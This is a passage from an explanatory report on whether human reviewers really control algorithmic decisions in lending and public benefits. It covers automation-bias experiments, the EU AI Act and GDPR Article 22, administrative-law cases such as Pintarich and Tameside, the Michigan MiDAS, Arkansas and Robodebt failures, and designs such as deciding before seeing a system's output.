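Someone who predicted a 20% risk would score 0.96 if the borrower repaid and 0.36 if the borrower defaulted. The average scores for the loans were:

| What participants saw | Average accuracy score |
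|---|---|
| The loan application only | 0.757 |
| The application and the system's prediction, then the true outcome after each answer | 0.779 |
| The application and the system's prediction | 0.802 |
| The application first, then the system's prediction and a chance to revise | 0.813 |
| *The system's predictions, with no person involved* | *0.823* |

The system's predictions helped people, but those who changed the predictions made them worse on average. They had the same seven facts about each loan as the system, so they had little to add. Another group also saw an explanation of the prediction, and a third got a form with the system's answer already filled in. Neither group did significantly better or worse than people who saw only the prediction.

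Telling people the true outcome made them less accurate, even though organisations often recommend feedback as training. Green and Chen found that many people reacted to the yes-or-no outcomes by making more extreme predictions. After the first loan, they predicted a risk of 0% almost three times as often. A bank that tells its officers which borrowers defaulted could have the same problem if the officers take each case as proof that they should have been certain.

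Participants could not reliably tell how accurate they or the system had been. In two of the loan groups, the more confident participants were less accurate. Judging accuracy was hard in this test because the system's accuracy varied only with the set of loans each participant saw, and most participants never learned who had repaid. Loan officers similarly don't learn whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid.

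The results for explanations were mixed. People who received explanations of the loan predictions relied more on the better predictions, as reviewers should. In the criminal cases, people who received explanations relied more on the worse predictions. An agency should therefore not assume that showing caseworkers reasons will help them recognise bad recommendations.

### A score that makes people more cautious

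A reviewer who accepts a score's estimate of risk can also be influenced by the score in another way. Green and Chen (2021) tested this with 2,140 laypeople in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. Some predicted the risk that applicants would default on a government home improvement loan, and others decided whether to grant the loan. Some people in each group saw the system's risk score. The experiment also included decisions on whether to detain defendants before trial.

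The score reduced people's average estimate of the risk from 38.5% to 24.3% and made the estimates more accurate. They still refused loans at about the same rate, even though lower risk estimates would normally lead to more approvals. The refusal rate was 22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Green and Chen explain this by a change in people's attitude to risk. They modelled the *log-odds* of a refusal, which is the logarithm of the chance of refusal divided by the chance of approval. If *r* is the perceived risk in steps of ten percentage points, their results give:

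**without the score: log-odds of refusal = −4.15 + 0.60r**

**with the score: log-odds of refusal = −3.41 + 0.65r**

For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30%, *r* is 3. The log-odds of refusal are −2.35 without the score and −1.46 with it, or refusal rates of 8.7% and 18.8%. At the same perceived risk, people who saw a score were therefore more than twice as likely to refuse the applicant.

The researchers then simulated what would have happened if the score had changed only people's estimates of risk. Refusals would have fallen from 22.2% to 14.9%, but with the change in attitude they rose to 23.2%. In a programme with 10,000 applicants, the gap between 14.9% and 23.2% would mean 830 additional refusals. The participants did not seem to notice their change in attitude. Those who had seen the score were *less* likely to say that decisions should depend on risk.

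Another possible explanation is that the people whose only task was to predict risk paid closer attention to the score than the people who decided on loans. The estimates of risk came only from the first group, because asking the second about risk would have made them think about it more. If the second group did pay less attention to the score, their estimates of risk fell by less than assumed in the model, and their attitude to risk changed less too.

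If the effect is real, some of the tests an auditor might use would miss it. An auditor can show two loan officers the same file with opposite recommendations to measure how much the content of the recommendation matters. But both officers have seen a recommendation, and both may have become more cautious. To detect that, the auditor would need to compare them with officers who decided without one. The effect also matters for benefits decisions, where the law may require a caseworker to weigh hardship as well as the risk of overpayment.

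Green and Chen acknowledge that laypeople in an experiment are not experts making real decisions, but they cite research in which judges and financial professionals showed similar biases. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study did no better than chance either. Neither comparison shows how an experienced caseworker would use a score on a real claim.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

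Reviewers may also accept the same advice more readily for some people than for others. Green and Chen examined this in the criminal cases of their 2019 experiment, since the loan data did not record applicants' race. They measured the score's influence on each prediction as:

**influence = (p − b) / (s − b)**

Here *b* is the average prediction of people who had not seen the score, *s* is the score, and *p* is the prediction of someone who had seen it. An influence of 0 means the person ignored the score, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

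When the score was higher than people's unaided estimate, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. For example, if people would estimate a risk of 30% without help and the score is 50%, they would raise their estimate to 40% for a Black defendant and to about 32% for a white one. The gap was much smaller among people who made their own prediction before they saw the score.

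In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc also looked for automation bias in Dutch public decisions. They found little sign of a general bias, because participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than a human expert's. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person's group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert, which the researchers call *selective adherence*.

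Selective adherence did not recur in an experiment with civil servants, conducted shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. The scandal may have made officials more alert to discrimination. In the Joint Research Centre's study, the professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about as much with a recommendation as without one, which also suggests that selective adherence is not universal.

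An overall override rate would hide selective adherence. If caseworkers accept 98% of the fraud flags on one group of claimants and 90% of those on another, an auditor can't see the difference from the average. Separate rates for each group would not prove selective adherence either, since the system might be wrong more often about one group. Auditors can test for it with seeded cases that have the same facts and recommendation and differ only in the claimant's name.

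### When staff caught the errors

The best contrary evidence comes from real casework in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare call screeners use a risk score to help decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) compared the scores screeners saw with those the system should have produced. They found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

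The difference probably came from what the screeners knew. A screener has heard the caller's report and can consult records about the family, so a low score looks odd next to a detailed account of an injured child. The bankers in the European experiment had no comparable way to discover that a grade was wrong. The screeners also had real discretion, because the score was only one part of their decision and the county had a procedure for departing from it.

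The German bank employee who understood that a severance payment would cover a customer's living costs was in a similar position. HIIG, the Berlin research institute behind that study of lending, argues that human judgment is indispensable in ambiguous credit cases. The Allegheny result supports this when the employee has information of their own. It also counts against reading *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) too broadly. Green concludes that most research suggests people cannot reliably oversee algorithms.

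The finding does not mean that screeners caught every error. The researchers did not choose which scores the fault affected, so the wrong scores may have appeared in cases that were easier to judge. The kind of error also matters, because a fault in the data can produce a score that looks plainly wrong for a particular family, whereas the wrong income in the housing-benefit example looked believable.

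### Three reasons for the same click

Suppose three caseworkers in different offices, Ana, Bram and Chloe, each review a proposal to stop a claimant's housing benefit because of an undeclared partner. The supposed partner is a lodger, and the rental contract is in the file. All three open the contract, approve the proposal after four minutes and write "Reviewed and agreed", so their logs are identical.

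Ana has 20 minutes for each case and reads the contract, but assumes the system must have found something she missed. Bram has 90 cases to finish that day and closes the contract before he reaches the page that names the lodger. Chloe reads the contract and knows the proposal is wrong, but nobody has ever asked her to explain an approval, and her manager asked for a written explanation the last time she rejected a proposal.

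An auditor could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time in a set of seeded cases:

| Test | Ana: misplaced trust | Bram: lack of time | Chloe: fear of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary seeded case | Misses the error | Misses the error | Approves despite the error |
| Same file without the recommendation | Recognises the lodger | Has to guess | Recognises the lodger |
| Same file and recommendation, with fewer cases that day | Probably still misses the error | Corrects the error | Approves despite the error |
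| Same file and recommendation, with an answer that managers cannot see | Misses the error | Misses the error | Corrects the error |

The results would be less clear in a real office. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which complex tasks and time pressure may have increased people's reliance on a system's advice, so Bram might trust the system because he never has time to find its mistakes. Chloe may not believe the auditor's promise that managers won't see her answers.

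De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite evidence that people show less automation bias when they are accountable to others. This seems to conflict with the experience of the Polish job centres, where advisers feared that overrides would attract scrutiny. The difference may lie in which decisions people have to account for. A caseworker who must be ready to defend every decision, not just overrides, has a reason to read the file.

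Some reviewers may accept a wrong output because it suits their employer, even when trust, haste and fear play no part. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals in their study, including four bankers. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system. A loan officer with this attitude may confirm a doubtful refusal because the bank wants to avoid risk, and would do the same if the recommendation came from a colleague.

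### A duty to be aware of automation bias

Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to address misplaced trust directly. It requires a system's maker to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and argue that regulators will find the duty hard to enforce.

Part of the difficulty is that the Act explicitly gives the duty only to the software company, which controls the design of the screen and the instructions. The bank or agency controls workloads, training and working conditions, which can also affect automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26 should be read as giving the bank or agency a share of the duty.

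A company might claim to have done enough by putting a warning in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be *effective*. If the warning has no effect on reviewers, the company has not enabled them to oversee the system effectively. But this interpretation requires somebody to find out whether the warning worked, which raises three problems:

- **Awareness is internal.** Courts do establish what people knew or intended, but a caseworker can know about automation bias and still be subject to it.
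- **One decision rarely proves bias.** Ana's approval of one wrong proposal could be an ordinary mistake. Psychologists usually demonstrate a bias with experiments and many decisions, and repeating a review process as an experiment could be too expensive for a court case.
- **The correct outcome is often unknown.** To show that a reviewer relied on a system too much, someone has to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided.

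Judging whether a reviewer accepted a wrong output can require first deciding which standard of fairness applies. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose maker considers it fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, so it fails the maker's test. The employer's reviewer might still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed ratio.

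For now, they expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the information reviewers were given and check the time stamps for signs of inattention. This is a weak substitute for a test, since the time stamps for Ana, Bram and Chloe are the same. Seeded cases would be better evidence where the facts have a clear answer. They would show whether an office has a problem, but not whether automation bias affected the claimant who went to court.

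There is also little reason to think awareness alone would be enough. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study knew their system could lead them to discriminate, yet they followed it as readily as others followed the fair one. This evidence is indirect, because the warning concerned the system's bias rather than their own, and the study had no unwarned group for comparison. A strong warning could also make reviewers reject sound recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on what reduces automation bias, so that companies would have to do more than inform people about the bias.

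### Meeting every condition without much control

The conditions for meaningful human involvement work better for Bram's and Chloe's cases than for Ana's. Bram's workload violates the Spanish condition on time, and Chloe's manager violates the Dutch and Spanish conditions on freedom from penalty. Ana meets every formal condition. She has the authority to reject the proposal, the training to understand it, the whole file, 20 minutes to read it and a manager who would support her, and she decides before the payment stops. The claimant still loses the benefit because of the system's mistake.

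Laux and Ruschemeier similarly conclude that an organisation could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and make its reviewers aware of automation bias, yet still be taking solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. They base this on the SCHUFA judgment, which emphasised how far the final decision depends on the score. If Ana follows nearly every proposal in this way, her agency will need more than her job description and training record to show that she, not the system, decides.

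## Whether anyone decided at all under administrative law

The claimant who lost her housing benefit after Ana's review can challenge the agency under administrative law, without relying on data protection law, because the agency is a public body. Administrative law governs how public bodies may use their powers. In this kind of challenge, called judicial review, a court checks whether the agency acted lawfully and does not decide the claim afresh. Among other things, judges examine whether an authorised person reached a decision, kept their discretion open, made enough inquiries and gave reasons where the law requires them. These rules generally don't apply to a bank that refuses a loan.

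### A tax letter without a decision

In 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An officer with the authority to do this discussed the debt with Pintarich, then typed some details into a program that generates standard letters. The resulting letter stated that the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, which it described as a "payout figure" that included interest. The officer did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich borrowed money because of the letter and paid on time, but the office later demanded a further A$344,604.90.

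In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, all three judges thought the tax office's letter naturally meant that the payment would settle the whole debt. They disagreed about whether anyone had decided to cancel the interest. The majority held that such a decision required "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward expression of that conclusion. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much. There was therefore no decision, and the tax office could still refuse to cancel the interest.

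Justice Kerr dissented and would have held that the letter bound the office, because an authorised officer had produced it in his ordinary work and anyone reading it would have taken it for a decision. In Kerr's view, an agency should not be able to disown such a letter on the ground that the officer had something else in mind. He warned that the expectation of human thought behind a decision might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. The majority thought the situation was unlikely to arise often, but Kerr doubted this because people and automated systems increasingly depend on each other. The High Court refused permission for a further appeal in October 2018, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

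Under Article 22, the absence of human thought gives a person extra protection against the outcome, but in *Pintarich* it prevented a man from enforcing a favourable outcome on which he and his bank had relied. The reasoning in *Pintarich* might help a claimant who receives an automated refusal, because the agency would not yet have decided the claim. But it might also leave no "decision" for a court to review.

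The majority did not settle that second problem. It acknowledged that its general description of a decision might not suit every legal issue, and it found little help in cases about which decisions are reviewable. *Deliberation and automation*, an article on the judgment, argues for a flexible, modern interpretation of "decision" in the Australian statute on judicial review. Parliament can also deal with the problem directly. Kerr cited an Australian business names law under which a computer program's decision counts as the agency's own.

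Under the majority's test, a rubber-stamped approval would usually still count as a decision. A caseworker who sees "proposed refusal" and clicks "approve" has at least concluded that the refusal should go out, whereas the tax officer had not considered the interest at all. The trial judge had described a decision as requiring deliberation, assessment or analysis, which sounds more demanding. But the officer had done none of these on the question of interest, so the courts did not have to say how much would have been enough.

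### Keeping an open discretion

A caseworker may reach a conclusion without having had a real choice. Public bodies in the UK may adopt policies on how they will use their powers, but a policy must not be so rigid that it fetters the decision-maker's discretion, as Luo (2025) explains in *Security, the Sussexes and Sir Geoffrey's Judgments*. If the policy is flexible enough, the public body must follow it unless there is a good reason not to.

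If the law gives caseworkers a choice, an instruction to approve every refusal that a system proposes could break the first of these rules. So could unwritten pressure not to override the system, as in the Polish job centres. A claimant would have to show only that the agency had ruled out exceptions in advance, not that the caseworker failed to think.

The rule against fettering discretion is less useful where the law leaves no choice. If housing benefit depends on a fixed income limit, a caseworker has no discretion to pay someone above it, so an agency can refuse every such claim without breaking the rule. The agency can still get the income wrong, but that is a question of fact and inquiry. An automatic cut-off would be much easier to challenge if it applied to a hardship payment that a caseworker "may" grant.

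### What an official has to find out

The British duty of inquiry comes from *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council*, a case reported in 1977. A newly elected council decided to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils quickly while teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary considered this unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the previous council's plan for comprehensive schools. The House of Lords ruled against him.

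In that case, Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it *unreasonable* for the council to proceed, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could manage without them.

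Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that this duty should also cover what officials know about a system that advises them. Even when a person's meaningful involvement takes a decision outside Article 22C, the public body remains responsible for it and needs a sufficient basis for relying on the system. Huq therefore argues that officials should make reasonable inquiries into whether the system is suitable and reliable, and that the extent of those inquiries should depend on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the output.

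This argument fits Ana's case well, because she trusted the system over the contract in front of her. Her agency could defend that trust if it had tested the system's fraud flags and found them dependable. If nobody had checked how often a shared address meant a lodger, the agency would have had little basis for trusting the flag over the contract.

The duty is hard to breach, however. As Huq explains, the public body mainly decides for itself which inquiries to make, and it doesn't break the law merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information the body had. An agency with a supplier's test report might therefore meet the duty, even if the report concerned a different group of claimants and an auditor would have wanted a fresh sample.

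The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where it puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the more officials rely on a system, the more a rational decision depends on information about the system's reliability. That is plausible, but it leaves a lot to the judge. Two judges could agree that an agency should have known its system's error rate but disagree about whether not knowing it was irrational.

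Others have applied the duty in similar ways. *AI in local decision making*, advice to councils from the law firm Browne Jacobson, warns that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where its key inputs came from or how good they are. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines the duty as a way to challenge public bodies that fail to collect information about how their systems work overall. For a benefits agency, that information might include a detection rate from seeded cases.

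Little case law tests these arguments. Panopticon's *AI and Policing*, a post on a barristers' blog, notes that more than five years passed between the *Bridges* judgment of 2020 and the next British ruling on AI in public decision-making, *Thompson*, in 2026. Both cases concerned the police. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, plans a project on automated decisions in the public sector, according to Local Government Lawyer.

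### Michigan's fraud findings

The best figures on what a human reviewer added come from Michigan. In October 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud by people who were receiving unemployment benefits or had received them in the previous six years. The federal appeals court ruling in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (Sixth Circuit, 2019) describes the process as the claimants alleged it. MiDAS flagged a discrepancy between records and sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, or gave certain answers, the system found that they had committed fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back, along with a penalty of four times the amount.

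Some flags came from "income spreading". Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost her job and truthfully reported no income for the remaining eight weeks. The system would divide her earnings by 13 and assume she had earned $500 every week. She would then appear to have hidden $500 a week while claiming benefits.

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed those that people had not appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

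| Who made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| An investigator, after the program raised the case | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The better-known error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 automatic findings. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), that review covered only some of the cases the system had flagged. Comparing 93% with 44% is therefore misleading, and the final figures of 85% and 44% are a fairer comparison.

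Even that comparison doesn't prove that investigators halved the number of errors. The agency had not assigned cases to them at random, so they may have received different kinds of cases. They may also have had better information. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) that these cases had involved contact with the claimant as well as staff. Contact would have helped especially with judging intent, which a payroll record can't show. In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud.

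Many errors survived human involvement because staff were working with wages averaged over a quarter, which could not show what a person earned in a given week. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this method. According to an interim count, by May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases that staff had worked on and reversed 6,872. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that 72% of these reversals involved averaged wages. That is about 4,950 cases, or a third of everything reviewed.

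The federal appeal court let the claimants' case proceed in 2019 because the agency had allegedly taken their property without adequate notice or a prior hearing. The US Constitution guarantees this right to *due process*. The court did not hold that only a human may find someone guilty of fraud. It also rejected the officials' attempt to blame the software, observing that "MiDAS did not create itself" and that the officials had enforced its findings. The lack of human review was part of the facts, but a caseworker's silent approval would not have given the claimants notice or a hearing.

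Four of the claimants then lost on appeal in 2023, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, published by FindLaw. By then, the evidence showed that the agency had sent them notices and given them a chance to appeal months or years before it took any money. The court granted two supervisors immunity because no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful. It did not decide whether the procedure was adequate, and the automatic findings were no longer at issue.

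Claimants did better in state court. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) held that people could recover damages from the state if it had violated their due process rights under Michigan's constitution. The state later agreed to a $20 million settlement, almost nine years after the events for some of those affected, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). One of the three original claimants, Karl Williams, had already dropped out because he sued more than six months after losing his property.

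In January 2017, a federal judge used human review as a remedy, ordering Michigan to stop collecting money on the disputed findings until staff had individually reviewed and affirmed each one (Associated Press, 2017). Such an order can stop an unlawful collection, but the 44% reversal rate is a reason to specify what staff must check. In Michigan, they needed weekly wage figures from the employer, which the agency said were often difficult to get.

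### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas had relied on nurses' assessments of need to allocate home care to people with severe physical disabilities, then switched to an algorithm. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), residents alleged that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour.

The residents won at trial in May 2018, when Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the formula. He ruled that the state had not given the public adequate notice before adopting the rule that allowed the formula, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The residents sued because the nurses had lost their discretion, but Griffen's ruling didn't depend on that.

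The state could therefore correct the legal fault without restoring nurses' discretion. It adopted an emergency rule and kept using the formula. Judge Griffen held the state in contempt, but the Arkansas Supreme Court overturned that finding 5–2, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. A federal official had told Arkansas that it could not let nurses use discretion when allocating hours under the programme. That position would have made it hard to argue that the state had unlawfully restricted their discretion.

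Arkansas later replaced the formula with a simpler system that still used algorithms. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by people who had fought the original formula, reports that the new system found 30% of those on the programme ineligible for any care and that many lost it before they could appeal. If that account is right, the residents won a case about public notice, then faced the same problem the Michigan claimants had complained of.

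### Robodebt and the missing payslips

Australia's Robodebt scheme also relied on averaged income. Before it began, staff who found a mismatch between a person's benefit and tax records normally looked for evidence of what the person had earned each fortnight, for instance by asking an employer. Under Robodebt, the government instead wrote to the person asking them to explain the mismatch. If they did not produce payslips, which could be several years old, the system spread their annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

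Someone who earned A$26,000 between July and December and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. The system would then calculate an overpayment for every fortnight from January to June, although they had earned nothing in those months. Software now did the calculation and recipients had to do the inquiry themselves, a change that a task map listing only "system" and "caseworker" would miss.

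In the Federal Court case *Amato v Commonwealth* in November 2019, the government accepted that a debt calculated by averaging annual income was invalid. With the government's consent, the court declared that the information before the decision-maker could not have satisfied them that the debt existed. Benefit law required the income for each fortnight, which an annual average does not show. The court did not have to weigh opposing arguments because the government conceded, and it did not base the declaration on the absence of a human decision-maker.

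The judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021 noted that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The royal commission into the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. It considered the removal of people from the process a key factor in the harm, but an employee who carefully averaged the same income would have produced the same unlawful debt.

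### How these tests compare with Article 22

The two kinds of law can treat the refusal of the warehouse worker's housing-benefit claim differently. Under Article 22, the refusal was solely automated because the caseworker could not really change it. In administrative law, the stronger objection is that entitlement depended on yearly income, but the agency assessed only one month's income by multiplying his March pay by twelve.

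This objection would remain if the agency gave the caseworker plenty of time and full authority but told them to use the same formula. The process might then satisfy Article 22 and still be unlawful. A fully automated system that used the correct yearly income could satisfy the duty of inquiry but would still need a legal basis under Article 22.

| Test | Would it catch a rubber stamp? | Who usually has to prove the failure? | What usually follows |
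|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 | Yes, if the reviewer had no real influence | In practice, often the organisation has to show what the reviewer did | Review on request, an explanation, an order to change the process or a fine |
| A decision was reached (*Pintarich*) | Rarely, because approving a proposal can be a conclusion | In *Pintarich*, the person relying on the letter had to establish a decision | The public body is free to decide, or still has to |
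| Open discretion | If a rule or instruction made the approval automatic and the law allowed a choice | The claimant | The court sets the decision aside and the public body decides again |
| Sufficient inquiry (*Tameside*) | If the reviewer's failure to look left out information that was essential | The claimant | The same |
| Notice and a hearing (US due process) | Not by itself | The claimant | A proper hearing, and sometimes refunds or damages |

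The duty of inquiry falls on the public body, so it could apply to Bram's case as well as Ana's. Bram's agency could not easily argue that it had taken reasonable steps to learn the facts if its workload prevented him from reading a document in the file. The claimant would not have to show whether he clicked out of haste or out of trust in the system.

Reasons can help a claimant find this kind of failure. The Michigan claimants alleged that a standard letter told them they had "intentionally misled" the agency without giving the facts behind the accusation. A letter telling the warehouse worker that his yearly income was €25,200 would at least let him see that the figure was wrong. But English law has no general duty to give reasons, although particular statutes and fairness often require them. Reasons are also poor evidence that the caseworker assessed the claim, because the system can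 write accurate and specific ones without the caseworker.

The burden of proof is the main weakness of administrative law for someone who suspects that an official rubber-stamped an automated decision. The Amsterdam court held Uber responsible for failing to explain what its reviewers had done, whereas a claimant in judicial review normally has to prove the fault. English public bodies must disclose relevant facts candidly once a case is under way, which helps, but they can't disclose an error rate they never measured. In a thesis on the British bodies that review automated decisions, Alshehri found that gaps in regulation and a lack of transparency and expertise hindered their work.

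Winning may not change the outcome either. A court that sets a refusal aside usually sends the case back to the same agency, which may refuse again after a proper inquiry. In England, the Senior Courts Act 1981 generally requires the court to withhold a remedy if the result would very probably have been much the same had the agency acted lawfully. That rule is unlikely to block a claimant who was wrongly refused, like the warehouse worker. It is a greater obstacle for someone who was correctly refused but never got a real assessment. Under Article 22, that person could still have demanded a human review.

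## Whether a different division of tasks restores control

An agency that loses in court and has to decide a claim again may give the reviewer the same two-button screen and the same workload. To keep the reviewer from rubber-stamping the system's output again, the agency has to change the reviewer's task. It can change when the reviewer sees the output, how easily they can accept it, which cases they get, or how many people examine each case. Staff can still find ways to rubber-stamp under each of these designs.

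### What a person adds to a system

Experiments give little reason to assume that adding a person improves decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, a system alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the system alone. That loss was 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). It was slightly larger, 0.27, for tasks in which people chose among fixed options, as a caseworker does when approving or refusing a claim.

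Combining people with a system improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations when people alone were better at the task, and reduced it by 0.54 when the system was better. In one set of experiments, people used a system that was 73% accurate to identify birds and detect fake hotel reviews. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the system. On the reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the system, which was worse than the system alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. A caseworker who can telephone an employer may resemble the people identifying birds, while a loan officer who sees only the data behind the score is closer to the people judging hotel reviews.

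In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the system's input. Only three experiments assigned separate sub-tasks to people and systems in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but the interval ran from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87, so they provide very little evidence on whether dividing tasks this way helps.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found a similar pattern in *AutoAnalysis*, a later synthesis that used AI agents to collect results from 420 papers on generative AI. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two performed better alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations. Dividing tasks between people and AI was associated with better results, but the analysis cannot show that the division caused them. The synthesis also excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, which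 many lenders and benefits agencies use.

Both syntheses measure performance, such as accuracy or speed, so they cannot show whether the person controlled the outcome. A reviewer may have real control and still make decisions worse.

### Deciding before seeing the output

Caseworkers who must record a decision before seeing the system's recommendation cannot simply approve that recommendation. Auditors can use this procedure as an occasional test, but an agency could also adopt it for everyday work.

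In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters if people judge before or after seeing an AI's assessment. They modelled the process on RisCanvi, a Catalan system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials reportedly disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time. In the first experiment, 150 laypeople in Spain read witness testimony about three defendants and judged their guilt. Half saw the AI's assessment before judging, and half saw it afterwards. The AI was wrong about the third defendant. Across two experiments, wrong advice made people less accurate, particularly when they saw it before giving their own judgment. The results of Green and Chen's loan experiment also slightly favoured predicting first.

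The method does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three interventions meant to interrupt automatic acceptance failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had already made their own assessment still moved about halfway towards the AI's, and time pressure strengthened the effect. A caseworker who estimates a claimant's undeclared income at €200 a month and then sees a system's figure of €600 might settle on €400, even though no document in the file supports that amount.

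Caseworkers can still rubber-stamp the recommendation if they treat their own first answer as a formality. Someone with 90 cases to finish can enter "refuse" without reading anything, look at the recommendation and change the answer to match. The agency can discourage this by storing the first answer and asking for a reason whenever it changes. It must also give caseworkers time to reach that answer, which removes much of the saving from automation. Deciding before seeing the recommendation would not have helped the warehouse worker, because the screen showed only the wrong income.

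### Handing over uncertain cases

A system can also withhold its prediction when it is uncertain and leave the case to a person, who then has no recommendation to follow. Researchers call this *selective abstention*, and the yellow light in German lending is a simple form of it.

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, measure uncertainty by *entropy*. If *p* is the estimated probability that a borrower will default, the entropy is:

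**H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)**

Entropy is 0 when the system is certain and 1 when it estimates the risk at 50%. A bank that set the threshold at 0.9 would refer applicants with an estimated risk between about 32% and 68% to a human reviewer. Entropy suits a system that switches from approval to refusal at 50%. But if a lender refuses anyone above a 10% risk, its closest cases are around 10%, where the entropy is only 0.47, so it would need to measure the distance from its own cut-off instead.

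Abstention does not catch confident mistakes. The system that multiplied one month's pay by twelve attached no uncertainty to the result, so it would not have referred the case to an officer. Sargeant and colleagues point out that officers may read the uncertain applications carefully and still rubber-stamp the confident predictions, so abstention moves the problem to those predictions.

### How abstention and friction affect discrimination

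*Selective friction* is an alternative to abstention. The system always shows its prediction but adds a warning, such as a yellow flag, when the prediction is uncertain. Sargeant and colleagues compared the two designs under British law, using consumer credit as one of their case studies.

Both designs can treat groups differently because a system's predictions are often less certain for people who are under-represented in its data. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and the predictions are uncertain for 100 people in the first group and 300 in the second. Under abstention, three times as many people in the second group wait for a loan officer, so that group's results depend more on which officer reviews the application. Under friction, everyone goes through the same process, but three times as many applications from the second group carry a warning.

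Under the Equality Act 2010, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Sargeant and colleagues think neither design is likely to qualify, because uncertainty is too loosely connected to any one characteristic. Indirect discrimination is more plausible. It occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation can't show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

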